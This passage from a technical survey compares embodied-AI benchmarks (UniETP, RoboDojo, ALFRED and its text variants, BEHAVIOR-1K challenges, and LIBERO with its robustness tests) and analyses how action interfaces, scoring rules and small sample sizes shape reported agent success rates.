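UniETP comes closer to this. Xu and colleagues let agents use the same set of commands in AI2-THOR, VirtualHome, Habitat and BEHAVIOR. They wrote 138 task templates, such as "open one A" or "wash one A then heat it", and filled them in with objects that each simulator supports. They kept only the tasks that a scripted expert could complete. The benchmark has 536 tasks, which agents can attempt in three modes.

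| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene information at the start | Rooms, furniture and movable objects | Rooms and furniture | Rooms |
| Help with the current image | A labelled box around each visible object | Same as M1 | None |
| Where the agent can jump to | Any room or object | Any room or piece of furniture | Any room |
| Composite commands, such as "heat with" | Yes | No | No |
| How the agent specifies an object | By its ID | By its ID | By drawing a box around it |
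| Types of action | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Limits on steps and failed actions | 50 and 10 | 50 and 10 | 150 and 30 |

M1 corresponds to a house where the agent already knows where everything is, M2 to a familiar house where people have moved the small objects, and M3 to a house the agent knows only from a plan of its rooms. In M3, the simulator compares the agent's box with the outlines of the visible objects and acts on the one that overlaps most, so the box can be somewhat inaccurate. All three modes allow small movements and turns, but they differ in the most powerful command available.

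Xu and colleagues tested models that predate GPT-6 Astra. The table gives success rates in percent. "Atomic" tasks, the simplest kind, have one condition to meet and are the only tasks Xu and colleagues ran in M3.

| Model | M1, all tasks | M2, all tasks | M1, atomic | M2, atomic | M3, atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 27 | 90 | 45 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 35 | 98 | 55 | 40 |
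| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 33 | 98 | 52 | 26 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 76 | 29 | 93 | 45 | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66 | 21 | 86 | 45 | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from 73% to 35% between M1 and M2, and GPT-5.5 drops from 72% to 27%. The mode affects scores far more than the choice between leading models does, and it also changes their ranking. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robotics, has the best score in M1 but is six points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in M2. With 536 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about two points, so the four leading models in the table are nearly indistinguishable in M1. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in M2 is harder to attribute to chance.

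The M3 results rest on much less data. Every atomic percentage that Xu and colleagues report matches a whole number of tasks out of 42, which suggests there are 42 atomic tasks. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 17 of them in M3, and the other two models completed 11 each. Even with so few tasks, the fall from M1 is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 38 of these simple tasks to 11.

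### What causes the drop from M1 to M2?

M2 removes both the composite commands and the list of movable objects, and no pair of modes changes only the composite commands, so the drop can't be attributed to action level alone. An agent in M1 that needs a hot potato can jump straight to the potato and heat it with one command. In M2 it has to search for the potato and then operate the microwave step by step. The limit stays at 50 steps even though the task takes more of them.

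Several results suggest that searching accounts for much of it. The split by simulator is the clearest. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rates:

| Simulator | M1 | M2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | 64% | 46% | 18 |
| VirtualHome | 82% | 64% | 18 |
| Habitat | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| BEHAVIOR | 79% | 15% | 64 |

BEHAVIOR goes from the second-easiest simulator to the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute the large drops in Habitat and BEHAVIOR to bigger scenes, where the agent has to search several rooms for a small object. AI2-THOR has one of the smallest drops, although losing commands like "heat with" might be expected to hurt most there because it has the richest object states and the most varied tools. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, shows a similar pattern, losing 66 points in BEHAVIOR and 28 in AI2-THOR.

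The atomic tasks support the same conclusion. Composite commands help little with opening one object or putting one thing inside another, but GPT-5.5's success rate on atomic tasks still halves. Xu and colleagues also found that many M2 episodes ran out of steps, typically because the agent hadn't found all the objects it needed.

None of this measures the effect of composite commands. To measure it, Xu and colleagues would need two more modes, M1 without the composite commands and M2 with them. A higher step limit in M2 would also show how many agents failed only because they were slow.

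### Knowing whether an action worked

High-level interfaces often also help by reporting whether each command succeeded, which the "action level" column doesn't record. Xu and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps by removing it, but only with Qwen3.6-27B.

| Feedback after each action | M1, all tasks | M2, all tasks | M1, atomic | M1, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, with a reason for some failures | 66% | 21% | 86% | 72% |
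| Success or failure only | 66% | 21% | 83% | 75% |
| None | 48% | 13% | 81% | 47% |

Giving the agent reasons for failure made no difference overall, but the simple success signal added 18 points in M1 and 8 in M2. In M1 the signal mattered more on longer tasks. Removing it lowered the success rate by only two points on atomic tasks, but by 28 on compositional tasks, which combine several atomic ones. If an agent fails to pick up a cup and doesn't notice, every later step that uses the cup is wasted.

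The model still received a new image after each action, so in principle it could have checked whether the action worked. Xu and colleagues conclude that current agents have difficulty judging this from images, but they tested only this model, and stronger ones might do better. A real robot has no simulator to confirm that it is holding the cup, so a benchmark that supplies this signal leaves part of the task untested.

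### One model, one set of tasks, five kinds of command

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* includes a more tightly controlled test. It uses RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times with each kind of command, for 126 episodes per kind. Astra received no demonstrations in this test. The five setups were:

- End-effector targets, the baseline. Astra specifies a position and orientation for the gripper (the "end effector") in fixed coordinates, then looks at the result before its next action.
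- Directional commands. Astra specifies a direction and a distance, such as 5 centimetres to the left.
- Joint angles. Astra specifies the angle of each joint in the arm.
- Fixed chunks. Astra specifies four end-effector targets at a time and sees the result only after all four.
- Adaptive chunks. Astra decides each time whether to specify one, two, three or four targets.

| Commands | Success rate | Successful episodes | Score with partial credit | Tokens per episode |
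|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-effector targets | 15.56% | 20 | 22.78 | 2.56 million |
| Directional commands | 18.06% | 23 | 26.61 | 1.91 million |
| Joint angles | 9.72% | 11 | 16.08 | 1.12 million |
| Fixed chunks of four | 11.39% | 16 | 17.97 | 0.43 million |
| Adaptive chunks | 20.00% | 26 | 26.36 | 1.15 million |

The success rate is the average of the rates for RoboDojo's five task groups, so it differs slightly from the number of successes divided by 126. The numbers of successful episodes can be calculated from the group percentages.

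The first three setups differ only in how Astra expresses a movement. They share the same task, robot, number of targets per decision and information about the scene. The comparison therefore isolates the representation of an action, whereas UniETP's modes also differ in searching and scene knowledge. The two chunking setups keep the representation fixed and change how often Astra sees the consequences of its actions.

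Joint angles gave the worst results. To move a gripper 5 centimetres to the left, an arm usually has to turn several joints at once, and turning one near the shoulder moves everything beyond it. Inverse kinematics calculates these turns when Astra gives an end-effector target, but Astra has to work them out itself when it gives joint angles. The study describes this as a gap between how multimodal models reason and how robots move, and recommends having the model issue meaningful commands while a controller handles the precise motion.

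The chunking results fit an equally simple explanation. An agent that commits to four movements can't react if the first one knocks the object over. Letting Astra choose how many movements to commit to at once avoided this and still used less than half the baseline's tokens. It could plan several movements across empty space, then one at a time near the object.

But these differences are small in absolute terms. Out of 126 episodes, directional commands succeeded in three more than the baseline, which could easily be luck. Adaptive chunks succeeded in six more, and joint angles in nine fewer. With so few episodes, even the joint-angle result is only suggestive. The gap between the best and worst setups, 26 successes against 11, is much less likely to be chance.

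On BEHAVIOR-1K, the same study reports that Astra completed 1% of 100 household tasks when it controlled the arms by joint angle and 37% when it used end-effector poses, which strengthens the case against joint angles. The commands were about the same size, with 23 numbers for joint angles and 21 for end-effector poses. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because the examples changed form along with the output. Astra had studied demonstrations of these tasks, and for the end-effector version the researchers converted the recorded arm movements into gripper poses.

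### Evidence from other robot agents

*PhysEvo* (2026), another project that uses Astra to control robots, found the opposite. In a task of sorting objects by description, the mean score was 100 with joint control, 40 with end-effector targets and 55 when Astra could use either. The test had only six episodes across three interfaces and two scene layouts, so each mean seems to come from two episodes and is weak evidence about which interface is better in general.

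An end-effector target specifies the gripper's position but not the elbow's. Inverse kinematics determines the posture of the rest of the arm, and in one *PhysEvo* run that posture got in the way. In another, the robot's software rejected an end-effector target, so Astra adjusted the joints directly and then reached the same pose. A higher-level command spares the agent the inverse kinematics calculation but also removes its choice of posture. In a crowded space, that choice may matter more than the saved calculation.

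*JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of robot agents based on GPT-6, tested interfaces at the same end of the scale. Its default is an absolute end-effector target, and neither of two alternatives beat it. One was a relative target, which gives the position and orientation as offsets from the current pose. *JustRUA* suggests that offsets are harder because every coordinate the model receives is in the fixed frame of the scene, so it must do an extra subtraction before each move. Over the same 42 episodes, the arm hit an object 20 times with relative targets and 7 times with absolute ones. The directional commands in the RoboDojo test are also relative, yet they led by three episodes, which is another reason to give that small lead little weight.

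The other alternative, "semantic operations", describes moves in higher-level terms but runs on the same movement function as the default, with no new control code or trained policy. The higher-level terms did not make the robot better at these moves. The agent adjusted its camera view 211 times, compared with 59 under the default, and dropped objects 35 times instead of 26.

*JustRUA* also shows how a step limit can distort these comparisons. Its default setup allows 20 steps, so an interface that fits more movement into each step lets the agent move more in total and can score higher even if the commands are no easier to use. *JustRUA* attributes an apparent gain in its own tests mostly to this effect, and its final version removes the limit.

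All these tests compare interfaces near the low end of the scale. There is less evidence about how adding a ready-made skill changes the same robot's performance on the same task. The closest case is a small trial on a real robot with two dexterous hands, also from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. When Astra wrote its own code for grasping a toy, it failed in all three one-hour attempts. With a human-written grasping script, it succeeded in all three, the fastest in nine minutes.

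## What do household benchmarks ask of an agent?

Household benchmarks use a small set of chores, such as fetching, washing, heating and tidying, but differ in how much of each chore the agent has to do. For example, later researchers reused ALFRED's tasks in three more benchmarks and gave the agent a different share of the work in each.

### From camera images to a list of skills

ALFRED has seven types of task. In the simplest, the agent moves an object from one place to another. In others it moves two objects of the same kind, puts an object in a movable container and then moves the container, or examines an object under a lamp. In the last three, the agent cleans, heats or cools an object before moving it. Shridhar and colleagues combined these types with 58 classes of object, 26 classes of receptacle (furniture and containers that hold things) and 120 rooms. A planning program with access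 to the full state of each room then produced three demonstrations for each of 2,685 combinations, for a total of 8,055.

The agent gets only the instruction and its camera image, which is much less information than the planner has. Under these conditions, five participants using a keyboard and mouse completed 91 of 100 tasks in rooms absent from the training data. The trained baselines completed at most 4% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and under 1% in unfamiliar ones.

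Shridhar and colleagues looked for where the baseline failed by replaying the expert's actions up to a point and letting the baseline attempt only the next sub-goal. They also gave less credit for slow successes, so an agent that took twice as many actions as the expert got half the score. In familiar rooms, the baseline scored 85% on heating an object but 51% on reaching the right place and 32% on picking something up. In unfamiliar rooms, it scored 22% on reaching the right place and 21% on picking something up.

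The agent's success rate, averaged over eight kinds of sub-goal, was 68% in familiar rooms and 46% in unfamiliar ones. If each of the 7.5 sub-goals in an average task succeeded independently at these rates, the agent would complete $0.68^{7.5}$, about 6%, of tasks in familiar rooms and $0.46^{7.5}$, about 0.3%, in unfamiliar ones. The actual rates on the same validation tasks were 3.7% and zero. Most of the difficulty was therefore in seeing and moving, which left researchers little to measure about planning.

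ALFWorld, released in 2020, replaces vision and movement with text descriptions of the room and text commands. To put a hot potato on the counter, an agent might go to the fridge, open it, take a potato, go to the microwave, enter "heat potato 1 with microwave 1", go to the counter and put the potato down. That takes seven commands, compared with about 50 actions in an average ALFRED demonstration. The agent still has to search, because the opening description lists the furniture but not what is inside it. ALFWorld drops the tasks with movable containers, leaving six task types. It let researchers test whether a text-only model can look in sensible places and carry out steps in the right order.

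LoTa-Bench, from 2024, gives a language model a list of skills, such as "find a potato" and "open the microwave". The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each skill as the next step of the plan, then executes the most probable one. This prevents failures from badly worded commands, so even a small model that has never learned the command format can be tested. The agent doesn't have to search for objects, because "find a potato" takes it straight to one, but it does have to operate the microwave one step at a time.

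EB-ALFRED, the part of EmbodiedBench set in AI2-THOR households, keeps these skills but gives the model a camera image and text feedback, and lets it plan many commands at once.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | One decision | Work the software does | Main abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Images, instruction | One of 13 actions, with a pixel mask when handling objects | Grasping | Seeing, moving and planning together |
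| ALFWorld | Text | A text command | Seeing, moving, operating appliances | Searching and ordering steps |
| LoTa-Bench | Instruction, earlier skills | A skill from a list | Seeing, moving, searching | Ordering steps |
| EB-ALFRED | Image, instruction, feedback | One or more numbered commands | Moving, searching | Ordering steps and reacting to failures |

A score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of how an agent would perform on the others. For example, an agent could complete nearly every text-based ALFWorld task without being able to recognise objects in images.

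### Searching for objects in Habitat

Language Rearrangement, which Andrew Szot and colleagues introduced in 2023, mainly tests search and understanding instructions. It has 150,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks in which a robot moves household objects around a simulated home. The agent chooses among 70 skills for navigating, picking up, placing, opening and closing, and ready-made controllers carry out the movements.

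The agent can navigate only to furniture and other receptacles, so it has to search for an apple before it can bring it to the sofa. If the apple is equally likely to be in any of five places, an agent that never repeats a visit needs three visits on average. One that forgets where it has looked needs more and may run out of steps.

The test tasks also vary the instruction in controlled ways. Some rephrase a familiar request or describe an object without naming it. Others add irrelevant text, ask for several objects, or make the request depend on a condition, such as whether the fridge is open. An agent may handle the plain request but fail the indirect one, even though both require the same movements. Szot and colleagues trained an agent built on a language model, and it completed 42% of the test tasks. EB-Habitat, the corresponding part of EmbodiedBench, gives the same 70 skills to general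 models that haven't had that training.

### How BEHAVIOR-1K defines a finished chore

ALFRED's tasks come from seven templates, while BEHAVIOR-1K's come from a survey of what people would want a robot to do. The BEHAVIOR-1K tasks include canning meat, setting mousetraps, hiding Easter eggs and rearranging kitchen furniture. Few BEHAVIOR-1K tasks fit an ALFRED template, and many involve more objects than an ALFRED task.

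Each activity has a definition in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), a logical language similar to the one behind ALFRED's goals. This is a simplified goal for boxing up books:

```
(:goal
  (exists (?carton.n.02 - carton.n.02)
    (forall (?book.n.02 - book.n.02)
      (inside ?book.n.02 ?carton.n.02))))
```

It means there is a carton with every book inside it. The endings come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and specify which meaning of a word applies. "Book.n.02" is the physical object rather than the work an author writes.

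Suppose the room has three books and two cartons. The software expands the goal into two alternative clauses, one for each carton:

- books 1, 2 and 3 are in carton A;
- books 1, 2 and 3 are in carton B.

The main score in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition on these activities, is the Q-score. As BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains, it is the fraction of conditions the agent has met in whichever clause fits best:

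$$Q = \max_{c} \frac{\text{conditions met in clause } c}{\text{conditions in clause } c}$$

If the agent puts two books in carton A and one in carton B, it meets two-thirds of the first clause and one-third of the second. Its Q-score is 0.67, and it doesn't count as a full success. An agent that puts two books in one carton and drops the third on the floor gets the same score. One that carries all three books across the house and leaves them beside the cartons gets zero, because it has met none of the conditions.

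The conditions also differ greatly in number between activities, which affects how the scores behave. *RoboHarness* (2026) reports each of five attempts at ten activities by RoboCoder-27B, a model that controls the robot through code. Four of the activities show the range:

| Activity | Q-score in each attempt | Mean | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a radio | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 3 |
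| Setting mousetraps | 0.67, 0.67, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Putting away Halloween decorations | 0.29, 0.29, 0.71, 1, 0.29 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Canning meat | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mousetrap scores are consistent with a goal of six conditions, with the agent meeting four or five in each attempt. The radio scores are all 0 or 1, which is consistent with a single condition. The agent's mean Q-score was higher for the mousetraps, a task it never finished, than for the radio, which it turned on in three of five attempts. Across all ten activities, its mean Q-score was 0.43, but it fully succeeded in only 11 of 50 attempts. Partial credit helps distinguish between weak agents, but someone who wants the chore done needs to know the success rate.

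### The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The first challenge used 50 of the 1,000 activities. People controlling the simulated robot took 6.6 minutes on average to complete an activity, and the longest activity averaged 14 minutes, according to the winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Their demonstrations run at 30 frames per second, so an average demonstration contains about 12,000 frames, each with a command for the robot.

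The robot was a simulated Galaxea R1Pro, which has a wheeled base that can move in any direction, a torso with four joints, and two arms with seven joints each. It has one camera on its head and one on each wrist. Teams could train on 200 demonstrations of each activity. The organisers tested the teams' agents on ten hidden starting layouts per activity, with a time limit of twice the average human time.

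| Team | Full success, hidden test | Q-score, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Comet (Nvidia Research) | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 0.159 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6% | 0.120 |

Over 500 episodes, the first and third teams were only eight full successes apart, but the winner's Q-score was more than 60% higher because SimpleAI's third-place agent made much less progress on the chores it didn't finish. The top two teams both started from the vision-language-action model π0.5. A separate "privileged" track let agents use extra information from the simulator, but its best entry scored only 0.095, so better information alone didn't make up for a weaker policy.

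The runner-up continued to improve its system and reported a Q-score of 0.345 on the validation layouts in *Openpi Comet* (2025).

### The 2026 round

The second BEHAVIOR Challenge expanded to 100 activities in seven houses, with 20,000 demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. The organisers removed the privileged track. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* limits agents to colour images, depth and the state of the robot's own body, though teams may use a different robot. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the number of hidden layouts per activity also rose from 10 to 20, and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time.

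Huawei's team, The North Star, rose from fourth place to first, with a Q-score of about 0.683 and full success in 48.2% of episodes. These figures come from *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase. The best full success rate was therefore about four times that of 2025.

The winning system learns mostly by writing programs. A coding agent reads the task description, watches demonstrations and experiments on training layouts. It then writes a program for the chore, runs it, and uses the logs and video to find errors, such as a grasp command that returned success while the object stayed on the table. People can also supply corrections at this stage. The coding agent's weights don't change, so any improvement is in the programs. At test time, the system selects one of the finished programs or a trained VLA, depending on the task.

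He and colleagues came second with almost the opposite approach. They trained a "world action model", which predicts future video together with the robot's actions, on all 20,000 demonstrations. Their system used no coding agent or closed model. It reached a Q-score of 0.615 and full success in 41.2% of episodes. With 2,000 hidden episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about one point, so the seven-point gap to the winner is unlikely to be chance. But the result doesn't show that writing programs is better in general, because the two systems differ in almost everything, including how much human help went into each.

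### Did the chores get easier?

The 2026 activities include all 50 from 2025 and 50 new ones, so the change in tasks could explain part of the rise. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, report scores in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that can be used to check this. Their trained policy scored 0.371 on the old activities, up from 0.260, and 0.392 on all 100, so it must have averaged about 0.413 on the new ones.

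The new activities were thus slightly easier for this policy. They are also shorter, since the average demonstration time fell from 397 seconds for the first 50 activities to 352 for all 100, which implies about 306 seconds for the new ones. But a difference of 0.04 in the Q-score can explain very little of the rise from 0.26 to 0.68, especially with a stricter time limit, so most of the improvement came from the agents.

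### General models on BEHAVIOR

Larchenko and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra as the controller for 14 activities after it beat their trained policy in trials. Astra controlled the robot with observation and movement tools, and began each episode from a saved copy of a practice session on training layouts. Its mean Q-score on these activities was 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained policy. The team picked them because the policy was weak and Astra did better, so the gap is not evidence about the other 86. It does show that the two kinds of agent fail on different chores, which helps explain why the winner also combined two kinds of controller.

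*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a 37% success rate for Astra across all 100 activities, with one episode each. The standard error is nearly five percentage points, so Astra's true rate could equal the runner-up's. Repeated trials would take a lot of compute and time because, as He and colleagues point out, Astra's preparation and execution averaged over 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per activity.

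*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports success rates for twelve settings, and BEHAVIOR's is one of the two lowest. One failure occurred while Astra was canning meat, the activity on which RoboCoder-27B scored zero five times. The robot was holding a jar beside the counter when its next movement tilted the jar and dropped it on the floor. In a chore this long, the agent has to carry out each step without undoing its earlier progress.

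*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports another result, for a system that combines a trained policy with a reasoning model. When the policy fails, the reasoning model diagnoses the problem and sends a correction that changes the policy's next movements. On the public layouts, the policy reached a Q-score of 0.604 and 40.6% full success alone, and 0.641 and 45.4% with the corrections.

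| Agent | Main method | Test | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | Written programs and a VLA | Hidden layouts | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | Trained policy with corrections | Public layouts | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| He and colleagues | Trained policy | Hidden layouts | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model with demonstrations | One layout per activity | not given | 37% |
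| Larchenko and colleagues | VLA, with Astra for some activities | Challenge submission | 0.446 | 27.3% |

Scores on public layouts can overstate a system's ability, because developers can see those layouts and tune the system to them. This doesn't always happen. He and colleagues measured a Q-score of 0.613 in their own tests, almost identical to their hidden-test score, and Comet's 2025 entry scored higher on the hidden layouts than on the public ones. The second row is still weaker evidence than the first and third, and it can't show which of those systems is better.

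### Which household tests are near their ceiling?

Agents have scored close to the maximum on ALFWorld for years, so a high score now does little to distinguish one strong model from another. In 2023, Reflexion, an agent that writes notes on its failures and then retries the same task, completed 130 of the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, though the retries inflated that figure. In 2025, a model with only seven billion parameters, trained with a reinforcement learning method called GiGPO, reached about 90% without retries.

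EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat are harder to judge because the scores given earlier, 56.3% and 59.0%, are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. UniETP has newer results from the same simulators, though on different tasks. Even with a list of every object and composite commands, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of the tasks in AI2-THOR and Habitat, and it did much worse without them. The leading models of early 2026 had therefore not solved household planning, especially when they had to search for objects.

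The organisers of a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026 also still considered EB-ALFRED hard enough for a competition. The EmbodiedBench Challenge used it together with the navigation tasks, and the five best teams advanced to a second stage with hidden tasks. The highest score an agent can realistically reach on EB-ALFRED is somewhat below 100%, because some instructions name the wrong object.

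BEHAVIOR has the most room for improvement. Even the winner finished fewer than half of its episodes. The time limit isn't the main obstacle, at least for a human operator, because demonstration times for the same activity vary by about 20%, so few human attempts would take more than 1.5 times the average. The results in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* suggest that unreliability is a larger problem than chores the system can't do at all. Its system finished 88 of the 100 activities at least once in ten attempts, but succeeded only about half the time on those 88.

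## What do manipulation benchmarks ask of an agent?

Most manipulation benchmarks take place at a single table. The objects are within reach and usually in view, so the agent has little to search for, and most of the difficulty is in moving the arm.

### What it takes to pick up a mug

A camera image shows the direction of a mug but not its distance, so the agent has to work out where the mug is in three dimensions. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* tested how well GPT-6 Astra does this on four tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with colour images alone, 60% when it also received the cameras' positions and optical settings, and 67.5% with a map of the true distance to every visible surface. Forty attempts per condition are too few to be sure of the smaller differences. When Astra had to estimate distances itself, its average error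 in three sample tasks was between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres, which is accurate enough for dropping a tin into a basket but not for pushing a plug into a socket.

The agent also has to choose a grasp that suits the surroundings. In one episode, Astra repeatedly tried to grip a mug from above even though a microwave door was in the way.

Images become less useful once the gripper touches an object, because they show little about weight, friction or how firm the grip is. On five tasks that depend on touch, Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with images alone and 50% when it also received the forces on the gripper as text. With 100 attempts per condition, that difference is much too large to be due to chance.

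The agent also has to notice when something goes wrong and correct it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the movement may have come too late. Each cause needs a different correction, but all three count as the same failure in a success rate.

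Some tasks leave much more room for error than others. *VLMbench* (Zheng, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022) sorts tasks by how tightly they constrain the gripper. In four of its eight categories, only the final position and angle matter. A cube can go anywhere in a container at any angle, while a prism needs one exact position and angle to pass through a matching hole. In the other four, the whole path matters. A full mug has to stay upright until the agent pours it out, and a door handle can only move along one arc. Opening a fridge and opening a microwave count as the same task because the arm makes the same kind of movement.

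### Six benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Simulator | Robot | Tasks | Demonstrations supplied | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (2021) | PyBullet | One arm | 34, in chains of five | 24 hours of people operating the arm freely | Average number completed out of five |
| VLMbench (2022) | CoppeliaSim | One arm | 8 categories with many variations | Generated by a motion planner | Success rate |
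| LIBERO (2023) | MuJoCo | One arm | 130, of which 40 are in common use | Recorded by human operators | Success rate |
| VLABench (2024) | MuJoCo | One arm | 100 categories | Generated automatically | Progress score |
| RoboCasa365 (2026) | MuJoCo | One arm on a wheeled base | 365, of which 50 are in the main tests | 612 hours from people, 1,615 hours synthetic | Success rate |
| RoboDojo (2026) | Isaac Sim | Two arms | 42 | 100 for each of 34 tasks, none for the other 8 | Success rate and partial credit |

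The scores in the last column aren't interchangeable. *CALVIN* (2021) introduced a benchmark for following several instructions in a row. *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes the usual test, which consists of 1,000 chains of five tasks. The score is the average number of tasks the agent completes per chain. If it completes each task with probability $p$, and a chain ends at the first failure, the expected score is

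$$p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5$$

This gives 3.69 tasks for a 90% reliable agent and 2.69 for an 80% reliable one, so a ten-point difference in reliability changes the score by one task. The training data also matters. CALVIN has four versions of its table, and *Chain of World* (2026) reports results for policies trained on all four and for policies trained on three and tested on the fourth.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *VLABench*, give partial credit within a task:

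$$PS = 0.2 \cdot \frac{\text{correct objects chosen}}{\text{objects to choose}} + 0.8 \cdot \frac{\text{steps done}}{\text{steps in the task}}$$

In a VLABench task with one object, one container and four steps, an agent that chooses the object and container correctly but completes only the first step scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. VLABench also has a demanding test of generalisation, in which a policy that has learned to pick up apples and bananas may have to pick up kiwis and mangos.

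*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs 50 episodes of each task. Its overall result is the average across five groups of tasks, so that large groups don't dominate. Each of the six memory tasks therefore counts twice as much as each of the twelve generalisation tasks.

### What a language model needs before it can take the test

Most of these benchmarks were designed to study how robots learn from demonstrations. *LIBERO* (2023) presents its benchmark as a test of lifelong learning, in which a robot learns new tasks one after another and should keep its earlier skills. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test. A policy first trained on single-skill kitchen tasks succeeded in 41.5% of attempts. After three further rounds of training on longer tasks, its success rate on the original tasks fell to 10.6%.

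Their other experiments tested how much training data helps. Trained on 500 demonstrations of each test task, a policy called GR00T N1.5 averaged a 43.7% success rate. This rose to 51.1% when it was first trained on a large collection of other kitchen data. On multi-step tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations, the best policy succeeded in 4.4% of attempts.

Questions like these don't apply to a general model with fixed weights. The test format doesn't suit such a model either, because it requires motor commands many times a second. VLABench assumes that general models "lack intrinsic action capabilities", so it gives them a library of ready-made skills to arrange in order, which tests planning but not movement. EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks instead require the model to output the binned arm commands described earlier.

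In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues let general models control RoboDojo's arms with very little help. The model receives three camera images, the positions of both grippers as numbers, and a text that explains the coordinate axes, the table height and the arms' reach. It gets no depth measurements or object positions. It outputs an end-effector target for one or both arms, and the next observation includes how far the gripper ended up from that target. The model can make 100 of these decisions per episode.

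The prompt also includes a short "recipe" from RoboDojo's documentation that describes the task and the stages that earn credit. Trained policies don't get this text, but their training included demonstrations of most tasks.

### How much of LIBERO can a policy memorise?

LIBERO is the most widely used of these benchmarks for trained policies, and many policies score above 95% on it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, scene, objects and goal as a task in the training data. Only the starting positions differ, often by too little to see. A policy could therefore score well by roughly repeating the demonstrations.

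To find out whether policies do this, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all score above 90% on the original benchmark, almost always failed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. The best result they report under position changes is 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks where the other two scored zero.

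One policy was instructed to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When a tin of alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the policy picked up the soup. When the dressing was removed altogether, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" made almost no difference to the movement. In another scene, a policy could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

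*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Different arm pose at start | Reworded instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
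| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

The original scores are poor predictors of the others. π0-fast has the lowest original score of the four but the highest when the camera is moved.

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates fairly little, but two other tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that this wasn't because the policies understand language well. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks barely changed, so the image alone must have been enough to identify the task. When they changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, success rates fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task.

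The policies still rely on their cameras despite this memorisation, since success rates also fell nearly to zero when every image was blacked out. Several policies had little trouble with extra objects on the table but a lot when the target was moved. These results suggest that the policies use vision to recognise a familiar scene and guide a familiar movement, but are much worse at finding an object in an unfamiliar place.

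*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that LIBERO rewards copying. Its system searches the demonstrations for moments that resemble the current one and reuses the actions that followed, without training a policy. It succeeds in 91.7% of LIBERO episodes. Its success rate also drops less under LIBERO-Plus's changes than that of any trained policy in the comparison, so a small drop on LIBERO-Plus doesn't prove that a policy understands the task.

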